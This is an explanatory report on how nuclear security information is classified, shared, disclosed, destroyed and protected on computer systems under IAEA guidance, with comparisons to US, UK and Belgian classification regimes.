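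The 2015 guide also tells operators to ensure that contractors vet all staff with access and apply the need-to-know principle. The 2025 draft says only that a state *could* set trustworthiness requirements for contractors. Reviewers from the United Arab Emirates wanted both contractors and their individual staff to obtain security clearance. The IAEA replied that one company cannot oblige another and referred the reviewers to its advice on contracts. But an operator has more power than this reply implies, because it can refuse to hire a firm that will not accept vetting.

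### Sharing it with other states

The national law that covers an operator may not apply to a foreign contractor. The IAEA suggests that the state either impose its requirements through the contract or require the firm to keep a local presence, which would bring it under national law. Two states can also agree that each will protect the other's information under its own rules.

The IAEA advises governments that share sensitive information to have an agreement requiring the recipient to protect it in line with the sender's requirements. Such agreements usually set out the protection required at each classification level. The governments should also consider freedom of information law, since a document exempt from release in one country may not be exempt in the other.

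As an example of shared rules, Article 24 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) places information from the Community's research programme under a security system if disclosure could harm a member state's defence interests. The IAEA's guidance does not cover defence information, but European governments faced the same problem of protecting information that several states would hold.

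Russia's Rosatom objected to the IAEA giving any advice on handling and disclosing information, arguing that each state defines its own rules. The objection appears in *NST070, Information Security for Nuclear Security* (2025), a later IAEA table of comments on the draft. The IAEA kept its advice but changed several passages to make clear that they apply only to nuclear security. It also pointed out that some of the disputed wording came directly from the 2015 guide, which member states had already approved.

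### Deciding what to disclose

The IAEA distinguishes sharing information from disclosing it. Organisations share information regularly with partners who need it, and disclose it to other organisations or the public as the need arises. The IAEA advises competent authorities to consider issuing guidance on what an organisation may disclose, to whom, how and under what conditions.

Part of that guidance should cover checking conference presentations, web posts and technical specifications for sensitive details before the public sees them. For example, an engineer could explain how a type of camera works but would have to remove a diagram showing where the cameras are.

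Freedom of information laws let the public request information that authorities hold. Authorities can usually refuse only if a specific exemption applies, such as one for national defence, security systems or personal information. In some states, a classification mark does not automatically exempt a document. An official who receives a request for a security plan marked Secret may therefore have to show that its contents fall under an exemption. This is easier if the author recorded why the plan was classified.

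Other laws, such as those on environmental reporting, also require disclosure. In 2015 the IAEA advised states to ensure that these laws allow exemptions for information that might affect national security. The 2025 draft advises states only to determine when the laws can allow an exemption, which gives more weight to openness but leaves operators with less certainty.

An organisation can release too much even if each answer is harmless on its own. The IAEA warns that people seeking improper access commonly send several requests to different parts of the same organisation. At the invented power station, someone could ask one office about midnight meals, another about Building 12 and a third about the north gate, and each might answer without knowing about the other requests.

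The IAEA advises sending all requests through one central office, if possible, and judging them by the same criteria. The office's staff can spot a pattern that no single department would see. But they may miss it if the requests arrive under different names over several months, so they need a searchable record of earlier answers. They also cannot review questions that employees answer informally by telephone.

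### Changing the level later

A request may show that a document no longer needs its classification. The IAEA advises organisations to decide on disclosure and reclassification through a formal review, and to record the reasons for any change of level. New threats, new technology, a change in a plant's status or an international agreement could justify reclassification. Organisations should also set a default interval for reviewing classifications, because otherwise nobody may think to question an old label.

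Under the IAEA's 2015 guide, if the organisation that created a document has closed, its successor takes over responsibility for the document's classification level. If nobody can trace a successor, the holder may change the level after consulting the competent authority. Whoever changes the level should notify current and past holders as far as possible. The 2025 draft leaves out these details, although they matter when a company closes or when many people hold copies.

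Notification works well when a document's classification level is lowered, since anyone who misses the message just keeps guarding the document too strictly. It works badly when the level is raised, and the IAEA accepts that raising it may be futile once the information has spread widely. The organisation can ask the holders in its register to return their copies, but the register does not list people who downloaded the file from a website or received it from a friend, and readers cannot return what they remember.

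After a leak, an organisation may be able to make the information less useful by changing what it describes. It can alter guard shifts or replace a lock within days, but it cannot easily move a reactor building. Information about permanent features therefore deserves more caution before its first release.

### Disposing of the plan

After a new version replaces a security plan, the old one may still describe existing walls and routes, so the operator cannot simply throw it away. The IAEA advises keeping sensitive information only as long as necessary, while retaining what the state needs for its public record.

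Operators may have to archive some records, such as accounts of nuclear material, old facility designs and documents covered by treaties, for historical, legal or security reasons. The competent authority should direct how the operator archives them, in coordination with the state's archive authorities. There should also be a standard procedure for taking custody of records if an operator closes, so that they aren't left in an abandoned office.

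Everything else needs to be destroyed in a way that nobody can reverse while the information is still sensitive. If a plan describes a building that will be used for decades, experts should judge that the destruction method will hold for that long. A digital file can be encrypted and its key destroyed, but this works only as long as nobody can break the encryption. The IAEA notes that quantum computers might undermine some widely used kinds of encryption. The operator also has to trace any copies held by contractors.

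### When secrecy gets in the way

The IAEA acknowledges that the need-to-know principle can seem to conflict with the need to share. People share information so that an organisation can do its work, cope with problems and innovate. For example, a quick warning about a security incident makes a leak more likely but may prevent greater harm elsewhere.

The IAEA's other example, mentioned earlier, is of engineers who cannot see crucial design information. If engineers replacing a pump's controller do not know that an alarm system uses the same power supply, they might overload the supply and disable both the controller and the alarm, even though everyone followed the secrecy rules.

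To avoid this, the IAEA advises that the people who design a facility and keep it running safely should know all the sensitive information relevant to their work, provided that this makes a nuclear security event less likely. An earlier version did not clearly limit the information to their own work. The IAEA narrowed the wording after reviewers from the United Arab Emirates objected that it was impractical for one person to know everything.

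This advice is useful, but its condition is too narrow to cover the IAEA's own example. Engineers who lack design information may cause an ordinary accident without the malicious act that a nuclear security event involves. The IAEA mentions safety as a factor in deciding who needs access, but it gives no similar test for safety or innovation.

The IAEA's general advice is to anticipate and balance the risks through an information security management system, the set of policies, procedures and responsibilities by which an organisation protects information. Managers plan measures, apply them, check the results and make corrections, then repeat the cycle. After a comment from Finland, the IAEA made this system part of the organisation's overall management, alongside safety and quality. That should at least bring security managers and engineers into the same process.

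The management system gives managers a process for making the decision and a reason to revisit it, but no way to compare a greater risk of a leak with a greater risk of an engineering fault. The IAEA also does not say who should decide if the security manager and the chief engineer disagree.

Without such a rule, managers have more reason to withhold information than to share it. A manager who shares a drawing that later leaks may face an investigation, but one who refuses to share it may never find out that an engineer made a worse design as a result. The draft's layout and wording add to the problem. In 2024 its basic rule on need to know and its exception for safety were in the same paragraph. They are now in separate chapters, and the basic rule limits sharing "strictly" to those who need to know. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed the word "strictly".

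An organisation could reduce this bias by setting a deadline for answering requests, recording refusals and letting safety staff appeal them. The IAEA does not propose any of these measures, though it wants decisions about permissions to be traceable, which would help. Smaller organisations may also have less freedom to strike their own balance, because the IAEA expects some states to give them a strict set of rules.

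### Reporting and investigating incidents

The IAEA advises states to require organisations to report information security incidents to the competent authority and to penalise those that fail to report in time, but it does not suggest a deadline. Its 2025 draft is also unclear about which incidents must be reported, since one passage calls for mandatory reporting of information security incidents in general while another limits this to "significant" ones. National law has to set the deadline and define which incidents count.

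Inside the organisation, employees should report every incident promptly, whatever the cause. In 2015 the IAEA added that embarrassment is no reason to stay silent. The 2025 draft drops that sentence but recommends confidential reporting. Confidentiality matters because an employee who left a safe open may fear punishment, and the IAEA does not suggest leniency for people who report their own mistakes.

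The organisation needs an incident response team with experts in information security, computer security, physical protection, law and operations. The team's plan should cover how to contain the incident, preserve evidence for a prosecution, notify the authorities and keep important functions running. Rosatom pointed out that the IAEA's computer guidance puts such arrangements in a site's contingency plans. The IAEA therefore lets organisations either write a separate plan or add a section to an existing one.

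Every incident needs an investigation that matches its severity. A document left unlocked but untouched is a minor incident, while the theft of a highly sensitive document on security procedures is a major one. Investigators should establish the timeline and root causes, and the organisation should then correct its procedures. It should record even minor incidents, because several of them may be early signs of a serious one. The competent authority should keep its own count of incidents by type and look for trends across the sector.

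### Checking that the rules work

The IAEA recommends regular drills, self-assessments and independent audits, along with external inspections by the competent authority or another authorised body, to find weaknesses that nobody has exploited or noticed yet. Internal reviewers know the site and can check it more often, while outside inspectors have less reason to overlook failings. Under the 2015 guide, inspections may be unannounced, so staff have no time to prepare.

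At the power station, an auditor could choose a few names from the access list and ask whether each person still needs the security plan. The auditor could also pick copies listed in the register and ask to see them. Each problem should be corrected by a set deadline, and someone should later check that the correction worked. The audit report also needs protection, because an attacker could use it to find weaknesses the operator has not yet fixed.

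## How are the computer systems that hold it protected?

A power station keeps much of its sensitive information on computers, including the access lists and document registers that an auditor would check. Some of these computers only store files, but others open gates or shut down a reactor. A document label such as Secret is little help in deciding how to protect a machine that opens a gate, so the IAEA grades computer systems by what they do.

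The method comes from two IAEA guides, *Computer Security for Nuclear Security* (42-G) and *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (17-T, 2021).

### From functions to systems

The operator first lists the site's functions, such as shutting down the reactor in an emergency or controlling who enters. The IAEA advises ignoring how the site performs each function until the list is complete. The operator then looks for the systems each function depends on.

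Working in this order helps operators identify equipment they might otherwise overlook. A maintenance laptop may connect to a control system only once a year, but it can still introduce malicious software. The IAEA therefore wants operators to assess anything that could connect temporarily to a sensitive system, including test equipment. Some dependencies lie outside the site, such as its water or power supply.

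Next, the operator estimates the worst that could happen if an attacker compromised each system. 42-G advises making the first estimate as if the system had no protection, and judging severity separately from likelihood. Otherwise a well-protected system could look unimportant, and the operator might remove its protection. For attacks that could cause an unacceptable release of radiation or the theft of nuclear material, the IAEA tells operators to set the likelihood at 1, treating the attack as certain. For other risks, operators usually have to use ratings such as high, medium and low, because no internationally accepted method for quantifying security risks existed when 17-T was published.

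A system that stops working is not the worst case. The IAEA puts it third in a list of four possible effects:

1. The attacker can change what the system does in any way, and nobody notices at first.
2. The system behaves unexpectedly, but the operator can see that something is wrong.
3. The system fails.
4. The system carries on as normal despite the attack.

Staff can respond to a blank screen, but they may trust a false reading on a screen that seems to work.

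One system may also serve two functions. The IAEA gives the example of a radiation detector that protects workers and reveals whether someone is carrying nuclear material out of the building. A failure might do limited harm to workers, but a thief could exploit it. The operator can either grade the detector for the more serious function or install two separate systems.

### Five levels of strictness

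A computer security level is the grade of protection that a function needs, and the system that performs the function is assigned the same level. Level 1 is the strictest. The research organisation RAND numbers its security levels for AI model weights in the opposite direction.

The IAEA's example in 17-T has five levels:

| Level | Typical system | Worst result of altering or disabling it | Network connections | Remote access |
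|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reactor protection | Radiation affects people off the site | Data may leave but not enter | No remote maintenance |
| 2 | Operational control, physical protection | Weaker safety, physical protection or emergency management | Data may leave for level 3; only acknowledgements and controlled signals may enter | No remote maintenance |
| 3 | Process displays not needed for operation | Other major effects, such as on power generation | No internet; a gateway limits traffic from level 4 | Remote maintenance case by case |
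| 4 | Work permits and maintenance records | Plant performance suffers, but only in the longer term | No internet; a gateway limits traffic from other company networks | Controlled maintenance, and selected services for approved users |
| 5 | Office software | No effect on safety or plant performance | Internet allowed with adequate protection | Authorised users |

The rules on people also become stricter towards level 1, where the operator gives access to as few staff as possible, logs everything they do and requires two people to be present. Level 1 systems should be simple enough for testers to check how they would withstand an attack.

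Some requirements apply at every level, such as checking users' identities, keeping backups and banning privately owned devices from the network. The IAEA does not let operators count these general measures towards the protection of any particular system, because the measures cover so many machines that staff cannot be relied on to apply them consistently.

Operators can choose how many levels of protection to use. Having many levels lets them match protection closely to each function but is complicated to run, while having few is simpler but means paying for stricter protection than some systems need.

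A regulator can prescribe the measures for each level, or it can set an objective and let operators design their own. According to the IAEA, prescribing measures makes inspection easier and may suit cases where both the threat and the possible harm are low, but it makes the regulator responsible if the measures are inadequate. Setting objectives gives operators more flexibility, but it requires expertise from both the regulator and the operators, and the state may have to share sensitive information about its adversaries. States can also combine the two, for example by setting objectives only for the most dangerous sites and prescribing measures for the rest.

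### Zones

A level determines how strictly the operator protects a system. A zone is a group of systems that share a boundary and have the same level. A site usually has many zones, and several can have the same level. For example, a plant may have two independent systems that can each shut down the reactor. Both need level 1 protection, but the operator can put them in separate zones so that malicious software in one does not reach the other.

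The most important function in a zone sets the security level for everything inside it, so a minor system in a level 1 zone has to meet all the level 1 requirements. This is one reason to keep strict zones small. Another is that connections between systems in the same zone are trusted, and the IAEA acknowledges that no security measure can effectively monitor or protect them against attack, so an intruder who gets into one system may be able to reach the rest.

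Equipment that guards a boundary between zones needs the security level of the stricter zone. This applies to firewalls, which filter network traffic, and to kiosks that scan memory sticks before staff take them into a zone. A kiosk that serves several zones can spread malware between them.

Zones are hardest to draw in a plant's main control room, where staff may use safety controls and email within a few metres of each other. The IAEA suggests keeping the networks separate, locking equipment panels and blocking unused ports. It also suggests separating the monitoring function from the rest of the reactor protection system. The equipment that prevents accidents stays near the reactor at level 1 and sends readings to a separate control-room display, so the display can be at level 2.

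### Which way data may flow

A data diode is a device that lets data travel in only one direction. A diode between a reactor protection system and its display lets readings out but gives an attacker who controls the display no network route back in. This works only if the protection system needs no instructions from outside.

A diode can't isolate systems that need to receive instructions. The level 2 system that raises or lowers the reactor's power, for example, has to receive commands from operators in the control room. The IAEA's solution is to put the controls and their network in a zone cut off from levels 3 to 5.

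Elsewhere, zones should communicate only with zones at the same or an adjacent level, and the more strictly protected zone should start the connection. The operator should limit traffic to a few entry points and check what passes through them, for example by rejecting a temperature reading outside the plausible range. Some states allow no exceptions to the one-way rule at their most dangerous sites.

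These rules protect integrity and availability by keeping commands and malicious software out. For a system that only manages sensitive information, the IAEA reverses the direction of flow, so that information may enter the restricted network but not leave it. It takes this rule from the Bell–LaPadula model, a standard set of rules for confidentiality. However, a server that accepts files from less protected computers may also receive infected files.

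A zone with no network connection still exchanges data with the outside world. In one hypothetical IAEA scenario, an engineer downloads a software update at home on an infected laptop. Company policy bans the laptop from the plant, so the engineer copies the update to a memory stick, and the malware copies itself onto the stick too. The malware then spreads through the control systems and forces the plant to shut down. The operator had considered only the risk of someone connecting an unauthorised computer.

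Software suppliers raise a similar problem. An attacker who controls a compiler, the program that turns written code into working software, could insert a hidden fault. If nobody checks the compiler's output, the IAEA assigns the compiler to the same zone and security level as the security system that will run the software. If the operator checks the output at a boundary, the compiler can have a different level, but the checks need the same level as the system they protect.

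### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means that an attacker has to get past several layers of protection. An intruder from the internet might have to cross levels 5, 4 and 3 before reaching anything at level 2. Detecting the intruder at an outer level can also give the operator time to respond before the attack reaches a sensitive system.

The layers have to differ. If a site uses the same model of firewall at every boundary, someone who finds a flaw in it can pass through them all. The IAEA advises using different devices or configurations, but warns operators to balance this against the added complexity, because complex systems tend to have more weaknesses and are harder for staff to understand.

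Even a firewall that works as designed may not stop an attack. In another of the IAEA's scenarios, a producer of nuclear isotopes publishes production figures through a server connected to the internet. A firewall lets only that server communicate with a database on the control network. An attacker takes over the server and uses the permitted connection to reach the database, then the control systems on the same network, which has no further defences.

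Operators can also remove features that an attacker might use, which the IAEA lists as including unused network connections and software, such as games. Removing these features matters most for safety systems, because operators may need a long time to approve a software update for them, and they don't need updates to fix features they have already removed.

The operator tests the layers against imagined attacks to find gaps. The IAEA wants different teams to set the requirements, carry them out and check the result. It also says that the attack scenarios used for checking must not be identical to those used in the design. A defence will probably pass a test that uses only the scenarios it was designed to stop.

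### Three systems at one site

Suppose the invented power station from earlier sections has to grade its reactor protection system, its database of access rights and an office document server that holds the site security plan. The levels for the first two follow the IAEA's examples, while the third is a judgement:

| System | Disclosure | Alteration | Loss of access | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
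| Reactor protection system | Low for readings, high for passwords and program code | High | High | 1 |
| Access rights database | Medium | High | Medium | 2 |
| Document server | High | Medium | Low | 3 |

The reactor protection system must detect dangerous conditions and shut the reactor down in time. An attacker who altered or disabled it could help turn a fault into an accident, so its security level depends on integrity and availability. Reading its measurements would be much less useful to an attacker. The IAEA notes that such data matters for controlling the plant only briefly, while the system is acting on it, although old logs may still need some protection. Confidentiality matters more for passwords and program code, because an attacker could use them to plan how to alter the system.

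The IAEA puts systems whose compromise could weaken physical protection at level 2, which would appear to include an access rights database, though the IAEA does not grade one by name. The main danger is that someone adds an intruder to the database, who then walks through the gate with a valid badge. An outage is less serious because guards can check people at the door until the database recovers. If the database leaked, an adversary could see which employees to bribe or threaten.

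Level 2 protection makes the database harder to keep up to date. The personnel department knows who has left or changed jobs, but its computers are on the office network, which should not send data into level 2. One solution is for a security officer to enter each change at a terminal inside the zone while a second person checks it. This is slower than an automatic update, so a former employee's badge may keep working until the change is entered.

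Unlike the reactor protection system, the document server is protected mainly to keep its contents confidential. The plant can run without the server for a day, and guards have the security plan on paper, so the main danger is that someone copies the plan.

The IAEA's example criteria for choosing a level consider only the consequences of compromising a system's integrity or availability. They would put the document server at level 5, where computers may connect to the internet. But elsewhere in 17-T, the IAEA expects sensitive digital assets, which include this server, to be at levels 1 to 3. It also lists the disclosure of sensitive information as a "high" consequence, one step below sabotage that causes an unacceptable release of radiation. An operator who applied the criteria alone would protect the security plan too weakly.

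The power station can avoid this by moving the security plan to a separate server at level 3 and leaving routine files on the office network. Staff would read and edit the plan on terminals in the same zone as the new server. Moving everything to level 3 would also protect the plan, but it would cut ordinary office work off from the internet.

### Where encryption can do harm

Encryption suits the document server, because a reader will hardly notice a short delay while a file opens. On a control system, however, it can interfere with the function it is supposed to protect. Encrypting and decrypting a signal takes time, and a valid command may not get through if a key expires or the keys at the two ends no longer match. Equipment that checks messages at a zone boundary also cannot read encrypted ones without the key, so an operator who encrypts temperature readings to keep them secret might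 fail to notice a false one.

Other access controls carry similar risks. Locking an account after several wrong passwords stops a thief from guessing, but it could lock out an operator who repeatedly mistypes a password during an emergency.

The IAEA advises in 42-G that computer security measures should not make safety or physical protection functions less effective or reliable. The guidance suggests, for example, that separate systems collect security records from control equipment without being able to affect it, and that staff run active security scans only when the equipment is offline. Following this advice, an operator might leave reactor signals unencrypted on a short cable inside a locked area, but encrypt the program code and passwords stored elsewhere.

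### Cloud services and AI tools

The IAEA's 2021 guides treat cloud services as computer systems that an operator must assess. When a sensitive system runs in the cloud, the provider controls the hardware and much of the software. The IAEA therefore calls for strict contract terms on matters such as who has access, how the provider separates customers' data and how it destroys data afterwards. The operator remains responsible for protecting the system even if the provider makes a mistake.

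Zones limit what can move to the cloud. According to the IAEA, a level 5 zone may have a loose physical boundary, as a cloud service does, but a level 1 zone needs a strict one. In its worked example, even level 3 equipment stays inside the site's protected area. An operator who followed that example could keep routine office files in the cloud, but not the server that holds the security plan.

Neither 42-G nor 17-T has separate rules for AI tools, so an operator would have to use the general method. Under the IAEA's advice on unassessed equipment, a new tool would be kept away from sensitive systems until someone had assessed it. Its security level would then depend on its function. A chatbot that drafts letters could be at level 5, but one that advises staff on reactor settings would need much stricter protection, because a false answer could lead them to take the wrong action. An assistant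 that searches every folder on a site would also bring together information that the operator had deliberately kept apart.

Large language models are poorly suited to level 1. The IAEA wants the most critical systems to be simple and predictable, and nobody can test every answer a language model might give.

The IAEA's *Computer Security of Instrumentation and Control Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (33-T, 2018) gives more detailed guidance on control systems. The IAEA has approved a revision. Advice on AI tools that help run a reactor would fit best in this guide.

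The IAEA held its third conference on computer security in Vienna from 11 to 15 May 2026, and planned it as a forum for authorities, operators and others in the field. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, reports organising a side event at the conference called "Thinking through Regulatory Challenges for AI and Computer Security in the Nuclear Sector". The title suggests that regulators were still working out which questions to ask about AI.

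## How do national classification systems differ from the IAEA model?

The IAEA lets each state use its own classification scheme, and some do not start from the harm a compromise would cause. The United States treats most knowledge about making nuclear weapons and nuclear material as secret because of its subject, under a category called **Restricted Data**. For security arrangements at civil nuclear sites, a US regulator lists unclassified information that its holders must still protect, called **Safeguards Information**.

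Restricted Data is a category defined by subject, and a document in it also carries a level such as Secret or Confidential. The category is unrelated to "Restricted", the lowest level in the IAEA's example scheme.

### How a whole subject became secret

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before any government asked them to. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, urged colleagues to hold back results that might help Nazi Germany build a bomb. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes the system that followed, in which a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit reviewed American fission papers before publication, starting in June 1940, and sent the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Journals would eventually print those papers with their original dates so that the authors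 would not lose credit.

One of the withheld papers reported how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. The measurement implied that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured the same property, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. If they had read the American result, their programme might have gone differently.

After the war, Congress tried to separate science from its applications. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have left basic research free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found the line too hard to draw, and news of Soviet spying in early 1946 strengthened the case for tight control. The final Act covered nearly everything. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced it, Congress defined Restricted Data as all data concerning:

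- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, which means plutonium and certain kinds of enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

The definition contains no test of harm. It excludes data that the government has declassified or moved to another category, and officials consider harm only when they decide whether to make either change.

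### "Born secret"

Most classified information in the United States is classified because an authorised official decided that it should be. Restricted Data requires no such decision, because it belongs to that category from the moment someone creates it. Officials call it "born classified", and critics often say "born secret". Congress never described Restricted Data as classified in the Act, but Quist infers that it is, because the Act provides for declassifying it.

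The rule also covers information that the government neither owns nor paid for. A private researcher may lawfully work out a fact about weapon design but may not pass it to anyone without authorisation. Quist points out that someone without a security clearance could create Restricted Data and then have no right to keep it.

The government has usually enforced this through requests. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped their private research on gas centrifuges for enriching uranium after a similar request.

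Since 1998, Department of Energy regulations have required the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to decide personally, in writing, before the department treats privately created information as Restricted Data. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned SILEX, a method of separating isotopes with lasers. The statute still implies that no such decision is needed.

### The *Progressive* case

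In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government asked the magazine to withhold the article and, when the magazine refused, sued in federal district court.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of the press, and American courts very rarely let the government block a publication in advance. The case raised the question of whether Congress could forbid people to publish what they had worked out without access to any secret document. Judge Robert Warren recognized that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage free speech, but he thought it would be worse to wrongly allow an article that might help another country build a hydrogen bomb. He granted a preliminary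 injunction, a temporary order that barred publication while the case continued. His decision depended on an estimate of harm as well as on the article's subject.

*The Progressive* appealed. Before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper published essentially the same information, and the government dropped the lawsuit because the information was no longer secret. The court lifted the injunction and the magazine printed the article.

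No higher court has decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when it restricts private speech. Warren's order came at a preliminary stage and does not bind other courts. Quist counts the case as the only one in which the government sued a private party that refused to comply. The magazines and companies that complied with the rule did not challenge it in court.

### How data leave the category

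The Department of Energy has to review Restricted Data continuously and declassify whatever it can publish without "undue risk" to defence and security. Under the 1946 Act, the government could release data only if publication would not harm security at all. Congress relaxed the test in 1954 because it wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. By the late 1990s the department had released almost everything about energy production, so that part of the definition now covers very little.

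The Departments of Energy and Defense can also reclassify data as Formerly Restricted Data if they agree that the data mainly concern the military use of weapons. Despite the name, these data remain classified, but military staff can see them with an ordinary military clearance. The Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence can make a similar transfer for information about other countries' nuclear programmes.

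US officials long believed that they could not reverse a declassification, and they came to regret some of their decisions. Between 1955 and 1978 the government released a great deal of information to promote nuclear power, and some of it helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than expected. India's nuclear test in 1974 added to the concern. In 1981 Congress therefore gave the Department of Energy a new category, Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, partly so that it could withhold data it had already declassified.

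### A regulator's list: Safeguards Information

Neither Restricted Data nor ordinary classification covered the security plans of commercial nuclear power stations. The plans were not Restricted Data because they described fences and guards rather than how to make nuclear material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civil reactors, could classify information about government programmes, but these plans belonged to private companies. In 1980 Congress closed the gap by letting the NRC control unclassified information about the physical protection of nuclear sites and materials.

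The list is in the eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. It includes:

- the complete security plan for a site
- the layout of alarms, and patrol routes and schedules
- lock combinations and passwords that belong to the security system
- the size, weapons and arrival times of response forces
- weaknesses that an inspection has found and nobody has yet corrected

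An employee can recognise most of these items without estimating the harm from disclosure. Several entries are also limited in scope or duration. A site drawing counts only if it shows security features that the public cannot easily see. The schedule for a series of shipments stops being Safeguards Information ten days after the last shipment, so no one has to declassify it.

Because lists can miss things, the regulations also cover other site-specific analyses if their release could reasonably be expected to make theft or sabotage significantly more likely. Congress chose this wording as a middle ground between two alternatives. Legislators rejected "could have" a significant adverse effect because it would have let the commission withhold information without showing even a slight probability of harm. They also rejected "is likely to", which would have required better than even odds.

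A companion section, also called *Protection of Safeguards Information*, requires anyone who produces, receives or acquires a listed item to protect it. Readers need a work-related reason, an FBI criminal record check and a background check. They must lock up unattended papers and process files on computers that no unauthorised person can reach through a network. A separate section, *Protection of Safeguards Information—Modified Handling*, covers sites and materials that need less protection.

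These rules are strict for information that is officially unclassified, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now wants to relax them. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), its June proposal, calls the limits on electronic handling "very restrictive" and out of step with the threat, which comes from non-state groups. The proposal would let staff view files from networked computers while the files stayed on a protected system, and discuss the information over commercial encrypted calls that meet a federal standard without first asking the commission to approve the technology. The commission says the present rules particularly burden companies that design security into new reactors from the start.

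The three methods can give very different answers for the same information:

| Information | IAEA model | Restricted Data | Safeguards Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site security plan | Graded by harm | Outside the subject | On the list |
| Table that converts reactor sensor signals into readings | Graded by harm, including harm from alteration | Within the original definition, but the government has released almost everything on energy production | Only if release would make theft or sabotage significantly more likely |
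| A private company's new way to enrich uranium | Sensitive only once someone has assessed the harm | Secret from its creation | Not on the list |

Both American categories restrict only disclosure. Protection of the sensor table against alteration has to come from the NRC's separate cybersecurity rules.

### The United Kingdom combines all three

British policy grades information mainly by the harm its disclosure could cause, as the IAEA advises, but it also includes a rule based on subject matter and a short list. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which regulates civil nuclear sites, publishes the current version, *The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003* (2024). It covers what British law calls Sensitive Nuclear Information.

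In 2001, Parliament defined two kinds of sensitive nuclear information. The first is any information that relates to uranium enrichment or could be used for it. The second is information about activities at nuclear sites that a government minister considers necessary to protect for national security. The regulator's simpler working definition is information about civil nuclear premises that would be valuable to an adversary planning a hostile act. Staff who relied on this definition alone could overlook enrichment know-how that is unrelated to a particular site but still covered by the statute. The regulator notes that the legal definitions take precedence.

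The author of a document then chooses a level by the likely consequences of a compromise:

- **OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE:SNI** is for information that could cause no more than moderate damage. It is typically less detailed and would affect only one layer of a site's defences.
- **SECRET** is for information that could threaten life or seriously damage national or nuclear security. It typically has enough detail to help an attacker defeat several layers or disrupt the response.

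TOP SECRET is also possible. Counting layers of defence gives an assessor a more concrete test than the IAEA's undefined terms "grave", "serious" and "significant" damage. The British definition of a compromise includes loss of integrity and availability as well as confidentiality, so a single label covers all three.

Some items need SECRET protection regardless of their author's judgement, including studies that confirm which areas of a site are vital and assessments of weaknesses that an attacker could exploit to reach those areas or the most sensitive nuclear material. Gas centrifuge information carries an extra marking, ATOLL, and is still classified under the older levels RESTRICTED, CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET. An enrichment company may therefore have to train its staff in two sets of labels.

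The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects each organisation to write a detailed classification scheme with examples from its own work, so that inexperienced staff do not have to classify documents from the regulator's policy alone. It requires organisations to encrypt digital files in storage and in transit. They must also report any actual or suspected theft, loss or unauthorised disclosure within 24 hours of learning of it, a deadline the IAEA does not suggest.

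### Belgium links documents to places and people

Belgium's rules are in a set of royal decrees dated 17 October 2011. Contractor guidance from Engie, whose subsidiary Electrabel runs the country's reactors, lists separate decrees on security zones, security certificates for people, and the categorisation and protection of nuclear documents.

Engie's *Individual security form for non-KCD personnel*, for outside workers at the Doel nuclear power station, shows how the decrees work together. A worker with a security clearance or certificate may see categorised or classified information and enter protected areas, as far as the assignment requires, but only after learning the site's security rules. One vetting decision covers access to both areas and documents, which suits contractors who need both. This makes the limit set by the assignment more important, because without it, a certificate that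 a welder needs to enter a building could also give access to the building's drawings.

Detailed rules did not guarantee compliance. In *Rigorous audit on how Electrabel ensures document security*, The Brussels Times reported that a 2016 audit of five Electrabel units found many breaches in how they protected confidential and secret documents. Only one unit managed its documents as the law required.

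### What the American review of the 1990s found

The United States has the most detailed public evidence on how secrecy by subject works over several decades. In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began an openness campaign by revealing, among other things, that the government had kept a fifth of its nuclear tests secret. In 1995 the Department of Energy asked a group led by Albert Narath to decide which of its information still needed protection. The results are in the department's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997).

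Seven working groups of people with security clearances went through more than 50 headquarters classification guides. About 800 local guides were also in use. The reviewers held public meetings and published a draft for comment. They recommended declassification action on 62 topics, including:

- the fact that a particular material is connected with the weapons programme or with a particular site
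- the presence of hazardous materials in specific weapons
- the size of the surplus stock of plutonium and enriched uranium
- production and dismantling records for weapon types that no longer exist
- much of the data on how lighter elements behave at extreme temperatures and pressures

The link between certain materials and certain sites was secret, which made it hard for staff to dispose of waste, report on it and follow the rules literally. Secrecy about quantities also limited public debate on the environment, health and nuclear policy.

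The reviewers also identified 137 other topics, mainly to do with weapon design and preventing unauthorised use, that needed stricter protection. Members of the public had asked for "high fences" around the truly sensitive subjects, and the reviewers agreed. Fewer people needed access because the weapons programme had shrunk, and releasing harmless topics would leave less material to guard. The department could then carry out thorough background investigations, check need to know more closely and strengthen physical security for what remained. The reviewers suggested either a new marking or the Top Secret level, but both would require someone to go through the existing documents and mark them again.

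They also asked whether secrecy could work at all, and found that the answer depended on the kind of information:

| Kind | Example | Can an adversary find it independently? | Can secrecy protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decisions | A shipping date | No, only by theft or a leak | Yes, with strict control |
| Facts of nature | How a material behaves under pressure | Yes, with skill and resources | Only for a time |
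| Methods and devices | A way to separate isotopes | Perhaps, or by finding a different method | Often for longer than a scientific fact |

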